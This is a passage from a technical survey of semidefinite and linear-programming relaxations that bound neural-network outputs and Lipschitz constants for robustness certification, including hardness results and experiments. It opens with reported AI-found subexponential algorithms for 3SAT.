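The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time 2^(o(n)), meaning with an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved it, with a deterministic algorithm that counts the solutions of such formulas. As Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the version checked in Lean has a running time of

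2^(O(n (log log n)²/√(log n)))

times a polynomial in the length of the formula. The manuscript's own bound has one factor of log log n instead of two. In both, the exponent grows more slowly than n, which contradicts the hypothesis.

*AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found a separate disproof. The model's algorithm beats exhaustive search only on formulas with more than 10^10000 variables. Voss also reported on 1 November that Impagliazzo and Paturi were reviewing OpenAI's results. Szeider checked the theorem statement in the Lean files and found that it correctly expresses a subexponential bound.

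The new algorithms are still far slower than polynomial time, so they don't contradict P ≠ NP. All the limits on approximation ratios in this section follow from P ≠ NP alone, including the one that Jordan and Dimakis stated under the stronger hypothesis.

The claim by Froese and colleagues that the exponent (ℓ − 1)d in their enumeration is essentially the best possible no longer has a proof. Their W[1]-hardness proofs still show that the exponent can't stay fixed as d grows, unless FPT = W[1], but they don't rule out an exponent that grows like √d. For a network with 100 inputs, that would mean an exponent near 10 instead of 100 or more. No such algorithm is known, and the subexponential algorithms for 3SAT do not provide one.

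## Semidefinite bounds on a network's output

A Lipschitz constant covers every input, but to certify one image a verifier needs only the network's largest output near that image. Let x̂ be the image and f the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. If the maximum of f is negative over the box of inputs with |x_j − x̂_j| ≤ ε for every j, then no perturbation of up to ε per pixel can make the wrong class score higher than the right one. Computing this maximum is NP-hard, but a second semidefinite program from 2018 bounds it from above. For convex two-layer networks without biases, on a box centred at zero, the bound is within a factor of K_G of the true maximum. With biases, no polynomial-time method has a constant approximation ratio unless P = NP.

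### A ReLU as three constraints

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, start from the fact that z = ReLU(t) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ t and z(z − t) = 0.

The equation forces z to be either 0 or t, and the two inequalities ensure that it is the larger. The limits on an input, l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j, can also be written as a quadratic inequality, x_j² ≤ (l_j + u_j)x_j − l_j u_j.

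Let v be the vector containing the number 1, all the inputs and all the hidden units' outputs, and let P = vvᵀ. The entries of P include every product of two variables, so all the constraints are linear in P. As before, the SDP keeps P positive semidefinite but drops the rank-one requirement. In a deeper network, each hidden layer has the same constraints, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next.

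As in the earlier relaxations, the entries of P are inner products of vectors. A unit vector e stands for the number 1, and a variable's value is the inner product of its vector with e. An input between −ε and ε becomes a vector of length at most ε. The input t of a hidden unit becomes the corresponding weighted sum of vectors, plus its bias times e. The equation z·(z − t) = 0 then places z on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to t, and the largest value z·e on that sphere is

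(‖t‖ + t·e)/2.

The ReLU equals (|t| + t)/2, so the relaxation replaces |t| with the length of a vector. The two agree if the vector is parallel to e, and otherwise the length is larger. This difference is the only source of error in a two-layer network. It affects only units with positive output weights, because the smallest value the constraints allow for z·e is exactly ReLU(t·e).

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the relaxation with f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs lie between −ε and ε. This function equals x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|), so its maximum is 2ε. For the SDP, the formula above gives

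x₁·e + (‖x₁ + x₂‖ + ‖x₁ − x₂‖)/2.

The first term is at most ε. The second is at most √2 ε, which it reaches when the two vectors have length ε and are perpendicular. Both terms reach their limits if x₁ = εe, so the SDP bound is (1 + √2)ε ≈ 2.414ε, about 21% too high.

### Comparison with linear programming

The main alternative in 2018 was a linear program (LP). It computes the range of each hidden unit's input. If the range runs from s to t with s < 0 < t, the LP allows the unit's output to lie anywhere between the ReLU and the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at s and t. In the two-unit example, both ranges run from −2ε to 2ε, so each unit's output can be at most half its input plus ε. These limits add up to x₁ + 2ε, so the LP bound is 3ε.

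For a single unit, the LP is never looser than the SDP. The SDP can be tighter when several units share inputs, because the same input vectors must satisfy the constraints for all of them, while the LP sets each unit's upper limit separately. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this advantage can grow with the number of inputs, for networks with d inputs between −1 and 1, m hidden units, random weights of +1 or −1, and output weights of 1. At x = 0, every hidden unit's input is 0, but the LP allows each unit's output to be d/2, so the LP bound is at least md/2.

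The SDP bound is at most the sum of the lengths ‖t_i‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √m times the square root of the sum of the ‖t_i‖², and that square root is at most √d ‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix stretches a vector. For random signs ‖W‖ is about √m + √d, which gives

SDP bound ≤ about m√d + d√m.

With 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, the LP bound is at least 196,000 and the SDP bound is at most about 31,500. The true maximum is no larger than the SDP bound, so the LP overestimates it by a factor of at least 6.

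### The experiments of 2018

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the SDP on three fully connected MNIST networks, with perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel and 1,000 random test images. Two of the networks had a single hidden layer of 500 units. One was their own earlier network, trained on the gradient SDP, and the other was a network that Wong and Kolter had trained on an LP bound. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units and was trained on PGD attacks, not to improve any certificate. The table gives the percentage of images that PGD made each network misclassify and the percentage that each method failed to certify.

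| Method | Trained on gradient bound | Trained on LP bound | Trained on PGD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack (lower limit on the error) | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| SDP on the output | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| LP on the output | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| SDP on the gradient | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

Only the output SDP gave useful guarantees on all three networks, and it beat each older certificate on the network trained with that certificate. The LP is exact for units that cannot switch within the box, but it failed on the first network because many of that network's hidden units could switch. On a typical image, 75% of them could, compared with 20% for the network trained on the LP bound.

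The images that the SDP could not certify tended to be closer to being misclassified. After a PGD attack, the correct class led by an average of 1.2 on these images, compared with 4.5 on the certified ones. Some of the uncertified images may therefore have been vulnerable to a stronger attack.

An SDP took about 25 minutes per image, and an LP took about 5 minutes. In the deeper network, the SDP also needed a range for every intermediate unit, which came from interval arithmetic. Without these ranges, the SDP failed on more than 90% of images.

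### Why an output bound has no natural ratio

A ratio makes sense for a Lipschitz constant because the constant is never negative and its zero has a fixed meaning. Neither is true of a network's output. In the two-unit example with ε = 1, the maximum is 2 and the SDP bound is 2.414, a ratio of 1.207. Adding 100 to the output lowers the ratio to 1.004, and subtracting 1.9 raises it to 5.1, although the SDP's error is 0.414 in both cases. If we subtract 2.2, the maximum is −0.2 and the bound is 0.214, so the ratio is negative and the SDP fails to certify a safe network.

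Certification depends only on the sign of the bound. *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2020) defines a network as robust if the maximum output stays at or below a threshold, which it sets to zero because any other value only shifts the output. A ratio of 1.004 is therefore little evidence that a certificate will succeed, since success requires the error to be smaller than the margin by which the network is safe.

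One could instead divide the bound on the increase f(x) − f(x̂) by the largest true increase. Adding a constant to f does not change this ratio, and in one case the ratio is also bounded.

### Without biases, on a box centred at zero

Suppose a two-layer network has no biases and no negative output weights, and each input lies between −ρ and ρ. Its output at zero is 0, and its maximum over these inputs is ρ times its ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant. The SDP for the formal Lipschitz constant approximates this constant within a factor of K_G.

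The output SDP has the same ratio, because here the two programs coincide. To see this, take the earlier program with its row vectors p_i as the inputs and its extra column vector as e. Each remaining column vector q_r occurs only in the product with its unit's vector t_r, so the best q_r points along t_r. Unit r then contributes its output weight times (‖t_r‖ + t_r·e)/2, which is exactly its contribution to the output SDP for ρ = 1. Therefore

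maximum output ≤ SDP bound ≤ K_G · maximum output.

The LP has no such constant ratio, because its error on the random networks above, which belong to this class, grows like the square root of their size.

### What biases do

Take a graph with n vertices, and write deg(v) for the number of neighbours of vertex v. Give the network one input and one hidden unit per vertex, and let

f(x) = Σ_v ReLU(x_v − Σ_{u adjacent to v} x_u − deg(v)),

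with every input between −1 and 1. All output weights are 1, so f is convex and reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where every input is −1 or 1.

If x_v = 1 and all neighbours of v have value −1, the input to unit v is 1 + deg(v) − deg(v) = 1. Each sign change lowers this input by 2, so any change makes it −1 or less and switches the unit off. At a corner, f is therefore the number of vertices with value 1 whose neighbours all have value −1. No two such vertices are adjacent, so they form an independent set. Conversely, setting x to 1 on an independent set and to −1 elsewhere switches on every unit in the set. The maximum of f is therefore the size of the largest independent set.

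For three vertices in a row, the corner (1, −1, 1) gives the two end units an input of 1 and the middle one an input of −5. The output is 2, the size of the largest independent set.

Zuckerman's theorem on independent sets implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method approximates the maximum of f within a factor of n^(1−c) for any c > 0. The maximum increase from the centre of the box is equally hard to approximate, since f(0) = 0. But the network's Lipschitz constant is easy to approximate within a factor of K_G, because f is convex.

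If the output may include a constant term, guaranteeing even a ratio that depends on n is at least as hard as computing the exact size of the largest independent set. Suppose a method had some finite ratio whenever the maximum is nonnegative. Its bound would then be zero exactly when the maximum is zero. We could apply it to f, f − 1, f − 2 and so on until the bound is zero. The number subtracted would then be the size of the largest independent set.

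Removing the biases from the network doesn't remove the difficulty if the box isn't centred at the origin, and a box around an image generally isn't. Writing x = x̂ + δ turns w·x into w·δ + w·x̂, and the second term acts as a bias. For the graph network, we can replace the biases with a single extra input y that lies between 4n² − 1 and 4n² + 1 and has weight −deg(v)/(4n²) in unit v. This changes f by at most ¼, so rounding its maximum still gives the size of the largest independent set.

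The semidefinite bound can be loose even for a single unit with a bias. On inputs between −1 and 1, ReLU(x − 2) is always 0. In the SDP, x may be a unit vector with x·e = ¼. The vector t = x − 2e then has length 2 and t·e = −1.75, so the bound is at least (2 − 1.75)/2 = 0.125. Interval arithmetic would show that this unit is never active, so a verifier could delete it.

In the graph network, the same error can add up even when interval arithmetic can't delete any units. Suppose a graph has 100 vertices, all adjacent to one another. Every unit can be on somewhere in the box, so none can be deleted. The maximum of f is 1, and the LP bound is 99. The SDP can set all the inputs to the same unit vector, with x·e ≈ −0.495, which gives every unit an output of about 24.25 and makes the bound at least 2,425. A bound based on the Lipschitz constant, which is 9,800, would be even looser. The SDP had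 the better guarantee without biases, but here the LP is far tighter. Many later SDPs therefore include the LP's upper lines as extra constraints.

### When the relaxation is exact

A relaxation with no approximation ratio can still be exact on many instances. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied when this happens for the related problem of finding the smallest ℓ2 perturbation of x̂ that brings the outputs of the last hidden layer within distance ρ of a target ẑ. The usual attack problem, where any misclassification suffices, is the limit in which ρ and the distance to the target both grow without bound. Since these problems minimise a distance, the SDP now gives a lower bound.

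With one hidden unit, the SDP looks for a vector x as close as possible to x̂e. The constraints confine the unit's output vector z to a spherical cap, the part of a ball beyond a plane. If the target point ẑe lies above the cap, its distance from the cap is

‖ẑe − x/2‖ − ‖x/2‖,

and this must be at most ρ. The expression is half the difference between the distances from x to two fixed points, 2ẑe and the origin. Its boundary is therefore a hyperbola, or a hyperboloid in more dimensions. The relaxation is exact if the allowed point closest to x̂e lies on the hyperboloid's axis, the line through e, because x then represents an ordinary number. If x̂e is too far away, a point on the side of the hyperboloid is closer than its tip.

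For example, let x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1. To bring ReLU(x) within ρ < 1 of the target, x must rise to 1 − ρ, a distance of 2 − ρ. For ρ = 0.4 the SDP gives the correct distance, 1.6. For ρ = 0.8 the true distance is 1.2, but a vector x with x·e = −0.28 and length 0.8 also satisfies the constraints, at a distance of only 1.039. Zhang proves that for ẑ = 1 and negative x̂, the SDP is loose exactly when

1/(1 + |x̂|) ≤ ρ < 1,

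which in the example means ρ from 0.5 up to 1.

For a whole hidden layer with weight matrix W, there are two sufficient conditions. The first is that x̂ already reaches the target, so that the distance is zero. The second requires a positive target for every hidden unit. If ẑ_min is the smallest of these targets, it requires

ρ < ẑ_min/(2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̂ − ẑ‖∞ < ẑ_min²/(2ρκ).

Here κ = ‖W‖² ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞ is at least 1 and grows as the weight vectors come closer to being linearly dependent. Roughly, the tolerance must be small and the image must not be too far from the target. The inverse exists only if the weight vectors are linearly independent, so the second condition never applies to a layer with more units than inputs.

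Adding a second hidden layer usually makes the SDP bound inexact, even if the layer doesn't change the network's output. ReLU(ReLU(x)) equals ReLU(x), but its SDP has separate vectors for the two layers. With one layer, z has to lie in a ball around the target, whereas with two, the first layer's vector only has to lie in the hyperboloid region, which contains short vectors that point well away from e. In the example with ρ = 0.4, adding the second layer lowers the SDP bound from the correct 1.6 to 1.433.

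Zhang found the same pattern in trained networks. On a small convolutional MNIST network, the SDP was exact on 100% of problems involving only the first layer and 0% of those involving two or more layers. For the usual attack problem, it was generally loose even with one hidden layer.

Two papers extend the exact cases to bounds on outputs. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives conditions under which DeepSDP, a related relaxation by Fazlyab and colleagues, is exact. The conditions cover a single hidden unit, inputs in an ellipsoid, and inputs in a box if each hidden unit has its own input. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) allows each unit that can switch within the box to share inputs with at most one other such unit. It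 uses a larger SDP, with variables for products of up to four of the original quantities. This SDP is exact if the shared inputs affect both units through a single combined number, and if each unit's private inputs can switch it on or off whatever the shared inputs are.

The independent-set network shows how restrictive this is, since three units share an input as soon as one vertex has two neighbours. Exactness theorems do not bound the error for networks that fail their conditions. An approximation ratio holds for every network in a class but may not give the exact value for any of them, as with the factor 1.207 in the two-unit example.

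### SDP verifiers since 2018

Most fast verifiers use bound propagation instead of a full SDP. They enclose each ReLU between linear functions and pass these back through the layers to the input. The method works well for ℓ∞ perturbations but can fail badly for ℓ2 perturbations, because it constructs the linear functions on a box around the ball of possible inputs. In n dimensions, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball.

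*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a small SDP to construct linear bounds for the ball itself. For example, the minimum of −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the unit disc is −√2. Bound propagation uses the lower bound −½(x₁ + x₂) − 1, whose minimum on the disc is about −1.707. SDP-CROWN replaces the constant 1 with 1/√2, which raises this minimum to exactly −√2. In general, the method improves this constant by at most a factor of √n. It adds only one parameter per layer.

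On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of 200 images in an average of 73 seconds each. PGD attacks showed that no method could certify more than 72.5%. The best bound-propagation verifier certified 6%, and multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants certified 47.5%. On a small MNIST network, where a full SDP was still feasible, SDP-CROWN was faster than the full SDP but certified fewer images. It certified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds per image, while the full SDP certified 53% in about 18 minutes, close to the upper limit of 54%.

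Chiu and colleagues had trained all these networks to have small Lipschitz constants. On other networks SDP-CROWN loses much of its advantage, because it encloses the possible inputs to each layer's ReLUs in an axis-aligned ellipsoid. A weight matrix usually tilts the ellipsoid, and an axis-aligned ellipsoid that contains the tilted one can be much larger. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the tilted shape and replace the computationally demanding semidefinite condition with a simpler one that implies it. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without Lipschitz control, this raised verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the previous best methods. They describe full SDPs as still computationally prohibitive above about 10,000 neurons.

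For ℓ∞ perturbations, SDPs derived directly from the 2018 program remain slow. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on a nine-layer MNIST network with 200 units per layer. The original SDP took more than 13 hours per image. Their version, which handles all wrong classes in one program and removes units that cannot switch between active and inactive, took 84 minutes per image. It certified 71 of 100 images, compared with 56 for the two earlier SDPs that finished the test. However, one of those two needed only 15 minutes per image, and both certified more images than the new method on a narrower network.

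Other work tightens the relaxation itself. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) splits the input t of each hidden unit into two non-negative parts, z and z − t, and requires all products of non-negative quantities to be non-negative in the matrix too. A constraint of this kind fixes the relaxation in the example ReLU(x − 2). Since 1 − x and z are both non-negative, we can add z·(e − x) ≥ 0. The ReLU equation gives ‖z‖² = z·x − 2z·e, so ‖z‖² ≤ −z·e ≤ 0, and z must be zero.

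On small random networks with two inputs, the stronger relaxation matched the exact answer in all but two instances, while the 2018 SDP became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the stronger relaxation stays this accurate on large trained networks. It is still an SDP of polynomial size, so unless P = NP, for any constant factor there are independent-set networks on which its bound exceeds the true maximum by more than that factor.

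## Deeper networks: semidefinite bounds without a known ratio

In a network with two or more hidden layers, the formal gradient contains products of on/off choices from different layers. Grothendieck's inequality concerns pairs of vectors, so it no longer applies directly. Two semidefinite programs, LipSDP for ℓ2 perturbations and GeoLIP for ℓ∞, give valid upper bounds at any depth, but the papers that introduced them prove no ratio for deeper networks. Applying Grothendieck's inequality once per hidden layer gives a ratio that grows exponentially with depth. It is not known whether a single ratio holds at every depth.

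### One more factor per layer

Take a three-layer network with weight matrices W and V and output weights u. Let y be the activation pattern of the first hidden layer and z that of the second. Entry i of the formal gradient is the sum of u_k V_kj W_ji y_j z_k over all first-layer units j and second-layer units k. For ℓ∞ perturbations we need the ℓ1 norm of this gradient, which adds a sign s_i for each input. The formal constant is therefore the maximum of

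Σ T_ijk s_i y_j z_k, where T_ijk = u_k V_kj W_ji.

Each term now contains three independent choices, and every further hidden layer adds another. An eight-layer network gives a polynomial of degree eight.

The earlier relaxations replaced a product of two signs with the inner product of two vectors, but an inner product takes only two vectors, not three. Fixing y leaves a problem about pairs again, but there are 2^n patterns y to try. Khot and Naor mention extensions of Grothendieck's inequality to three or more vectors, but do not cover them in their survey because nobody had yet connected these extensions to combinatorial optimisation.

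### Cubic forms in general

For arbitrary coefficients T_ijk, no constant ratio is possible. In a list of equations where each fixes the parity (even or odd) of the sum of three 0-or-1 variables, a random assignment satisfies half the equations on average. If signs s_i = ±1 represent the variables, the number of satisfied equations minus half the total is half the value of a cubic form Σ a_ijk s_i s_j s_k.

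Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations from systems where none satisfies much more than half. The maximum of the cubic form is large in the first case and near zero in the second, so approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard. Using separate sign vectors for the three positions raises the maximum by at most a factor of 10, so trilinear forms are also NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. Håstad's theorem therefore rules out a constant-factor approximation for general forms of this kind unless P = NP, although Wang and colleagues describe the problem as open.

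Khot and Naor report the stronger result that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves an approximation ratio of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0 unless NP has quasi-polynomial algorithms.

The best known polynomial-time ratio is of order √(n/log n) for n variables. Khot and Naor's algorithm draws the first sign vector at random, which leaves a problem about pairs of variables that an SDP solves within a factor of K_G. A typical draw achieves only about 1/√n of the maximum. But with probability of order n^(−1/4), a draw achieves about √(log n/n) of it, so the algorithm makes about n^(1/4) draws and keeps the best. *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* shows that their analysis is almost tight.

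A verifier could not use that algorithm directly, because its output never exceeds the maximum and so is not an upper bound. *New SDP Roundings and Certifiable Approximation for Cubic Optimization* (Hsieh, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) achieves the same order of ratio with an SDP, whose value is always a valid upper bound. They replace the random draws with a fixed list of polynomially many sign vectors. For any weights, at least one vector on the list does as well as a lucky draw, and the SDP includes extra constraints that use this fact. They also note that on random cubic forms the standard SDP overestimates the maximum by a factor of about n^(1/4).

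Networks do not produce arbitrary cubic forms. Grouping the terms by first-layer unit gives

Σ_j y_j · (Σ_i W_ji s_i) · (Σ_k u_k V_kj z_k),

so each y_j multiplies just one product of two sums. Wang and colleagues point out this special structure but had no technique for turning it into a ratio.

The limits for two-layer networks carry over to deeper ones. If g is a two-layer network, ReLU(g(x)) has three layers and the same formal constant, because leaving the added unit on is optimal. Further ReLUs can be added in the same way. So at every depth it is NP-hard to achieve a ratio below √(π/2) for ℓ2 or, by the Unique Games theorem, a ratio below K_G for ℓ∞. The much stronger hardness of general cubic forms does not carry over to networks of fixed depth, as the ratio derived below shows.

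### Treating the gradient as a polynomial

LiPopt, the tool by Latorre, Rolland and Cevher that was looser and slower than the SDP on two-layer networks, works with the polynomial directly. With every variable scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it looks for the smallest number B such that B minus the polynomial is a non-negative combination of products of factors x_i and 1 − x_i. These products are never negative, so B is a valid upper bound. For example,

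1 − x₁x₂ = (1 − x₁) + x₁(1 − x₂)

proves that x₁x₂ is at most 1. Finding the best combination is a linear program. Allowing more factors per product tightens the bound but makes the program much larger.

The number of factors must be at least the number of layers. Wang and colleagues' smallest MNIST network has 784 inputs and 8 hidden units, or 792 variables, which give about 1.3 million products of up to two factors and 665 million of up to three. LiPopt can leave out some products when connections are missing, but this network is fully connected. With three factors, the projected time to compute a single constant was at least 200 hours, so Wang and colleagues could not run LiPopt on any network with more than two layers.

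Polynomial optimisation is also too general to have a constant ratio, even at degree two. For a graph with 0-or-1 variables x_v, the maximum of

Σ_v x_v − Σ_{edges uv} x_u x_v

is the size of the largest independent set. An independent set scores its own size. Any other set loses 1 for each edge inside it, so removing one endpoint of such an edge never lowers the score. As Zuckerman's theorem rules out a ratio of n^(1−c) for independent sets, it also rules one out for polynomials of this kind. Wang and colleagues argue on similar grounds that the polynomial view discards the structure that makes two-layer networks approximable.

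### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid high-degree polynomials by following a change through the network one layer at a time. Take two inputs to a two-layer network and let δ be their difference. The input to hidden unit r changes by t_r = w_r·δ, whatever its bias. Let h_r be the change in the unit's output. A ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so h_r lies between 0 and t_r, which means that

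h_r (t_r − h_r) ≥ 0.

The network's output changes by Σ u_r h_r. Now choose a non-negative number λ_r, called a multiplier, for each unit, and suppose that

ρ‖δ‖² − (Σ u_r h_r)² ≥ 2 Σ λ_r h_r (w_r·δ − h_r)

for every vector δ and all numbers h_r. For changes that the network can produce, the right-hand side is non-negative. The left-hand side is then non-negative too, and √ρ is a valid ℓ2 Lipschitz bound.

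Both sides are quadratic in δ and the h_r, so the condition is that the block matrix [−ρI, WᵀT; TW, uuᵀ − 2T] has no positive eigenvalue, where T is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. The blocks are linear in ρ and the multipliers, so minimising ρ is an SDP.

The network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how such a proof works. With both multipliers equal to 1 and ρ = 1, the difference between the two sides is

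(δ − h₁ + h₂)²,

which is never negative. LipSDP therefore gives the exact constant, 1, while the norm product gives √2 · √2 = 2.

For a deeper network, LipSDP imposes the same slope constraint on every hidden unit, and the output changes of one layer determine the input changes of the next. The simplest version, LipSDP-Layer, uses one multiplier per layer. Setting each layer's multiplier to the product of the squared norms of all later weight matrices gives exactly the norm product, so the optimal bound is never worse than that. LipSDP-Neuron allows a separate multiplier for each unit, so it is at least as tight as LipSDP-Layer.

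For a network with one hidden layer of 3,000 units, LipSDP-Neuron took 735 seconds and LipSDP-Layer took 473. Fazlyab and colleagues handled a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units each by splitting it into pieces of five layers and multiplying the bounds for the pieces. This took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 with LipSDP-Layer.

On MNIST networks with five hidden layers, they judged their bounds to be close to the true constant because the bounds were not far above a lower bound, the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. For ReLU networks, this norm is the gradient norm with every unit on, so it is a lower bound on the formal constant but not necessarily on the true one. For example, the norm is 2 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), whose true constant is 1.

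### Why LipSDP has a ratio on two-layer networks

Wang and colleagues proved that LipSDP-Neuron gives the same bound as the earlier ℓ2 program on a two-layer network. If the changes are scalars, the slope constraint means that h_r = y_r t_r for some y_r between 0 and 1. The output then changes by (Ay)·δ, and the largest such change over all allowed y and all δ of length 1 is the formal constant.

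To relax this problem, replace each entry of δ with a vector δ_i, and let the squared lengths of these vectors sum to 1. The vector h_r now lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to t_r. Let e be a unit vector, and measure the output change in the direction of e. The largest contribution of unit r is

u_r t_r · (e + c_r)/2

for some unit vector c_r that points along t_r or directly away from it. The vector (e + c_r)/2 plays the part of the unit's on/off value. Adding up the contributions and collecting the terms for each input gives

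½ Σ_i δ_i · (Σ_r A_ir c_r + m_i e),

where m_i is the sum of row i of A. These are the columns of the matrix M = [A | Ae], each multiplied by its own unit vector. Choosing the best δ_i turns the expression into ½√(tr(QX)), the objective of the ℓ2 program.

LipSDP is the dual of this vector problem. Every allowed choice of multipliers gives an upper bound on the vector problem's maximum, and the best choice gives the exact maximum. On two-layer networks, LipSDP-Neuron therefore has an approximation ratio of √(π/2) for the formal constant.

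### A tighter variant that is not a bound

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds multipliers for pairs of units. These rely on a slope constraint for the difference between two units:

(h₁ − h₂) ((t₁ − t₂) − (h₁ − h₂)) ≥ 0.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this constraint is false. Suppose the inputs to two ReLUs are 0 and 1 at one point, and −1.5 and 0 at another. The inputs differ by 1.5 and 1, and the outputs by 0 and 1, so the left side is (−1) · (0.5 + 1) = −1.5.

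The mistake comes from mixing two kinds of comparison. The slope constraint holds between two ReLUs at the same network input, but a Lipschitz bound compares each ReLU with itself at two network inputs. The difference between one ReLU's change across those inputs and another's need not satisfy any slope constraint.

The resulting "bound" can be far too low. The network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) has Lipschitz constant 1, since it rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0. Its two units have the same input weight, so t₁ = t₂, and the false constraint becomes −(h₁ − h₂)² ≥ 0. This would force the output to be constant, so LipSDP-Network accepts every positive ρ, however small. Pauli and colleagues give a similar example with two tanh units, whose output closely follows a cosine curve.

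Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that LipSDP-Network's values almost coincided with the simple lower bound and took this as a sign of accuracy, but an unsound method can also produce such values. The flaw does not affect LipSDP-Neuron or LipSDP-Layer, because they use no pairs.

### The multi-layer program for ℓ∞

Wang and colleagues adapt the method to ℓ∞ perturbations by replacing the limit on the length of δ with a constraint δ_i² ≤ 1 for each input and maximising the output change directly. They keep the slope constraints. The dual of this problem is the multi-layer version of GeoLIP, which they tested on MNIST networks with 64 ReLUs in each hidden layer.

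| Layers | GeoLIP bound | Largest sampled gradient | GeoLIP ÷ sampled | Norm product | GeoLIP time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 529.42 | 311.88 | 1.70 | 9,023.65 | 120.9 |
| 7 | 5,156.5 | 1,168.8 | 4.41 | 1.42 × 10⁷ | 284.3 |
| 8 | 8,327.2 | 1,130.6 | 7.37 | 8.24 × 10⁷ | 329.5 |

GeoLIP improves on the norm product by a factor of 17 at three layers and almost 9,900 at eight. How close it comes to the quantity it bounds is much less clear. For the eight-layer network, the results establish only that

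1,130.6 ≤ true constant ≤ formal constant ≤ 8,327.2.

The sampled value is only a lower bound on the true constant, so the factor of 7.37 combines the sampling error, the gap between the true and formal constants, and the error of the relaxation. Wang and colleagues do not know how large the gap between the true and formal constants is in deeper networks.

The local search suggested for two-layer networks could also be used on deeper networks to measure how much of the gap comes from the relaxation. The polynomial for the formal constant is linear in each layer's choices when the other layers' choices are fixed, so a program can optimise one layer at a time and repeat.

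### Applying Grothendieck's inequality once per layer

Wang and colleagues left open whether multi-layer GeoLIP has a ratio that doesn't depend on the network. Grothendieck's inequality gives one that depends only on the number of layers. The proof for three layers starts from the vector form of the program.

Each input is now a vector δ_i of length at most 1, and first-layer unit j has input vector t_j = Σ_i W_ji δ_i. As in the two-layer case, each second-layer unit k contributes a vector (e + c_k)/2 in place of its on/off value. For each j, let g_j be the sum of u_k V_kj (e + c_k)/2 over k. The SDP bound is then the sum of the inner products h_j·g_j. Since h_j is never longer than t_j,

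SDP bound ≤ Σ_j ‖t_j‖ ‖g_j‖.

The next step is to find signs and on/off values that achieve a fixed fraction of this sum. For any non-negative weights on the units j, Grothendieck's inequality gives signs s_i for which the weighted sum of the |Σ_i W_ji s_i| is at least 1/K_G times the weighted sum of the ‖t_j‖. By the minimax theorem of game theory, there is then a single random choice of signs that works for every unit at once, in the sense that

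average of |Σ_i W_ji s_i| ≥ ‖t_j‖/K_G for every j.

In the same way, some random pattern z makes the average of |Σ_k u_k V_kj z_k| at least ‖g_j‖/K_G for every j.

Draw s and z independently, and flip all the signs in s with probability ½. Then switch on unit j exactly when its two sums have the same sign. The flip makes this happen half the time, so unit j contributes on average at least ‖t_j‖ ‖g_j‖/(2K_G²) to the formal gradient's norm. No choice can exceed the formal constant, and therefore

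formal constant ≤ SDP bound ≤ 2K_G² · formal constant.

Since K_G is at most 1.7799, the ratio is at most 6.34 for any layer width. For LipSDP-Neuron, replacing the random signs with Gaussian numbers lowers the ratio for three-layer networks to 2√(π/2) K_G, which is less than 4.47.

A network with h hidden layers needs h applications of the inequality, and the ratio for ℓ∞ becomes 2^(h−1) K_G^h. This is constant for any fixed depth, which is why the hardness of general cubic forms does not apply to networks of fixed depth. But the ratio quickly becomes too large to be useful as depth increases. For the eight-layer MNIST network, which has seven hidden layers, it is about 3,600. This guarantees only that the formal constant is at least 2.3, while sampling already gives a lower bound of 1,130.6.

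The bound from this proof may be far from tight. The proof loses a factor of K_G at every layer and a factor of 2 at every layer but one, without showing that all these losses can occur in the same network. For three-layer networks under ℓ∞ perturbations, it shows that the best polynomial-time ratio is at most 6.34, while the Unique Games theorem implies that this ratio is at least K_G unless P = NP.

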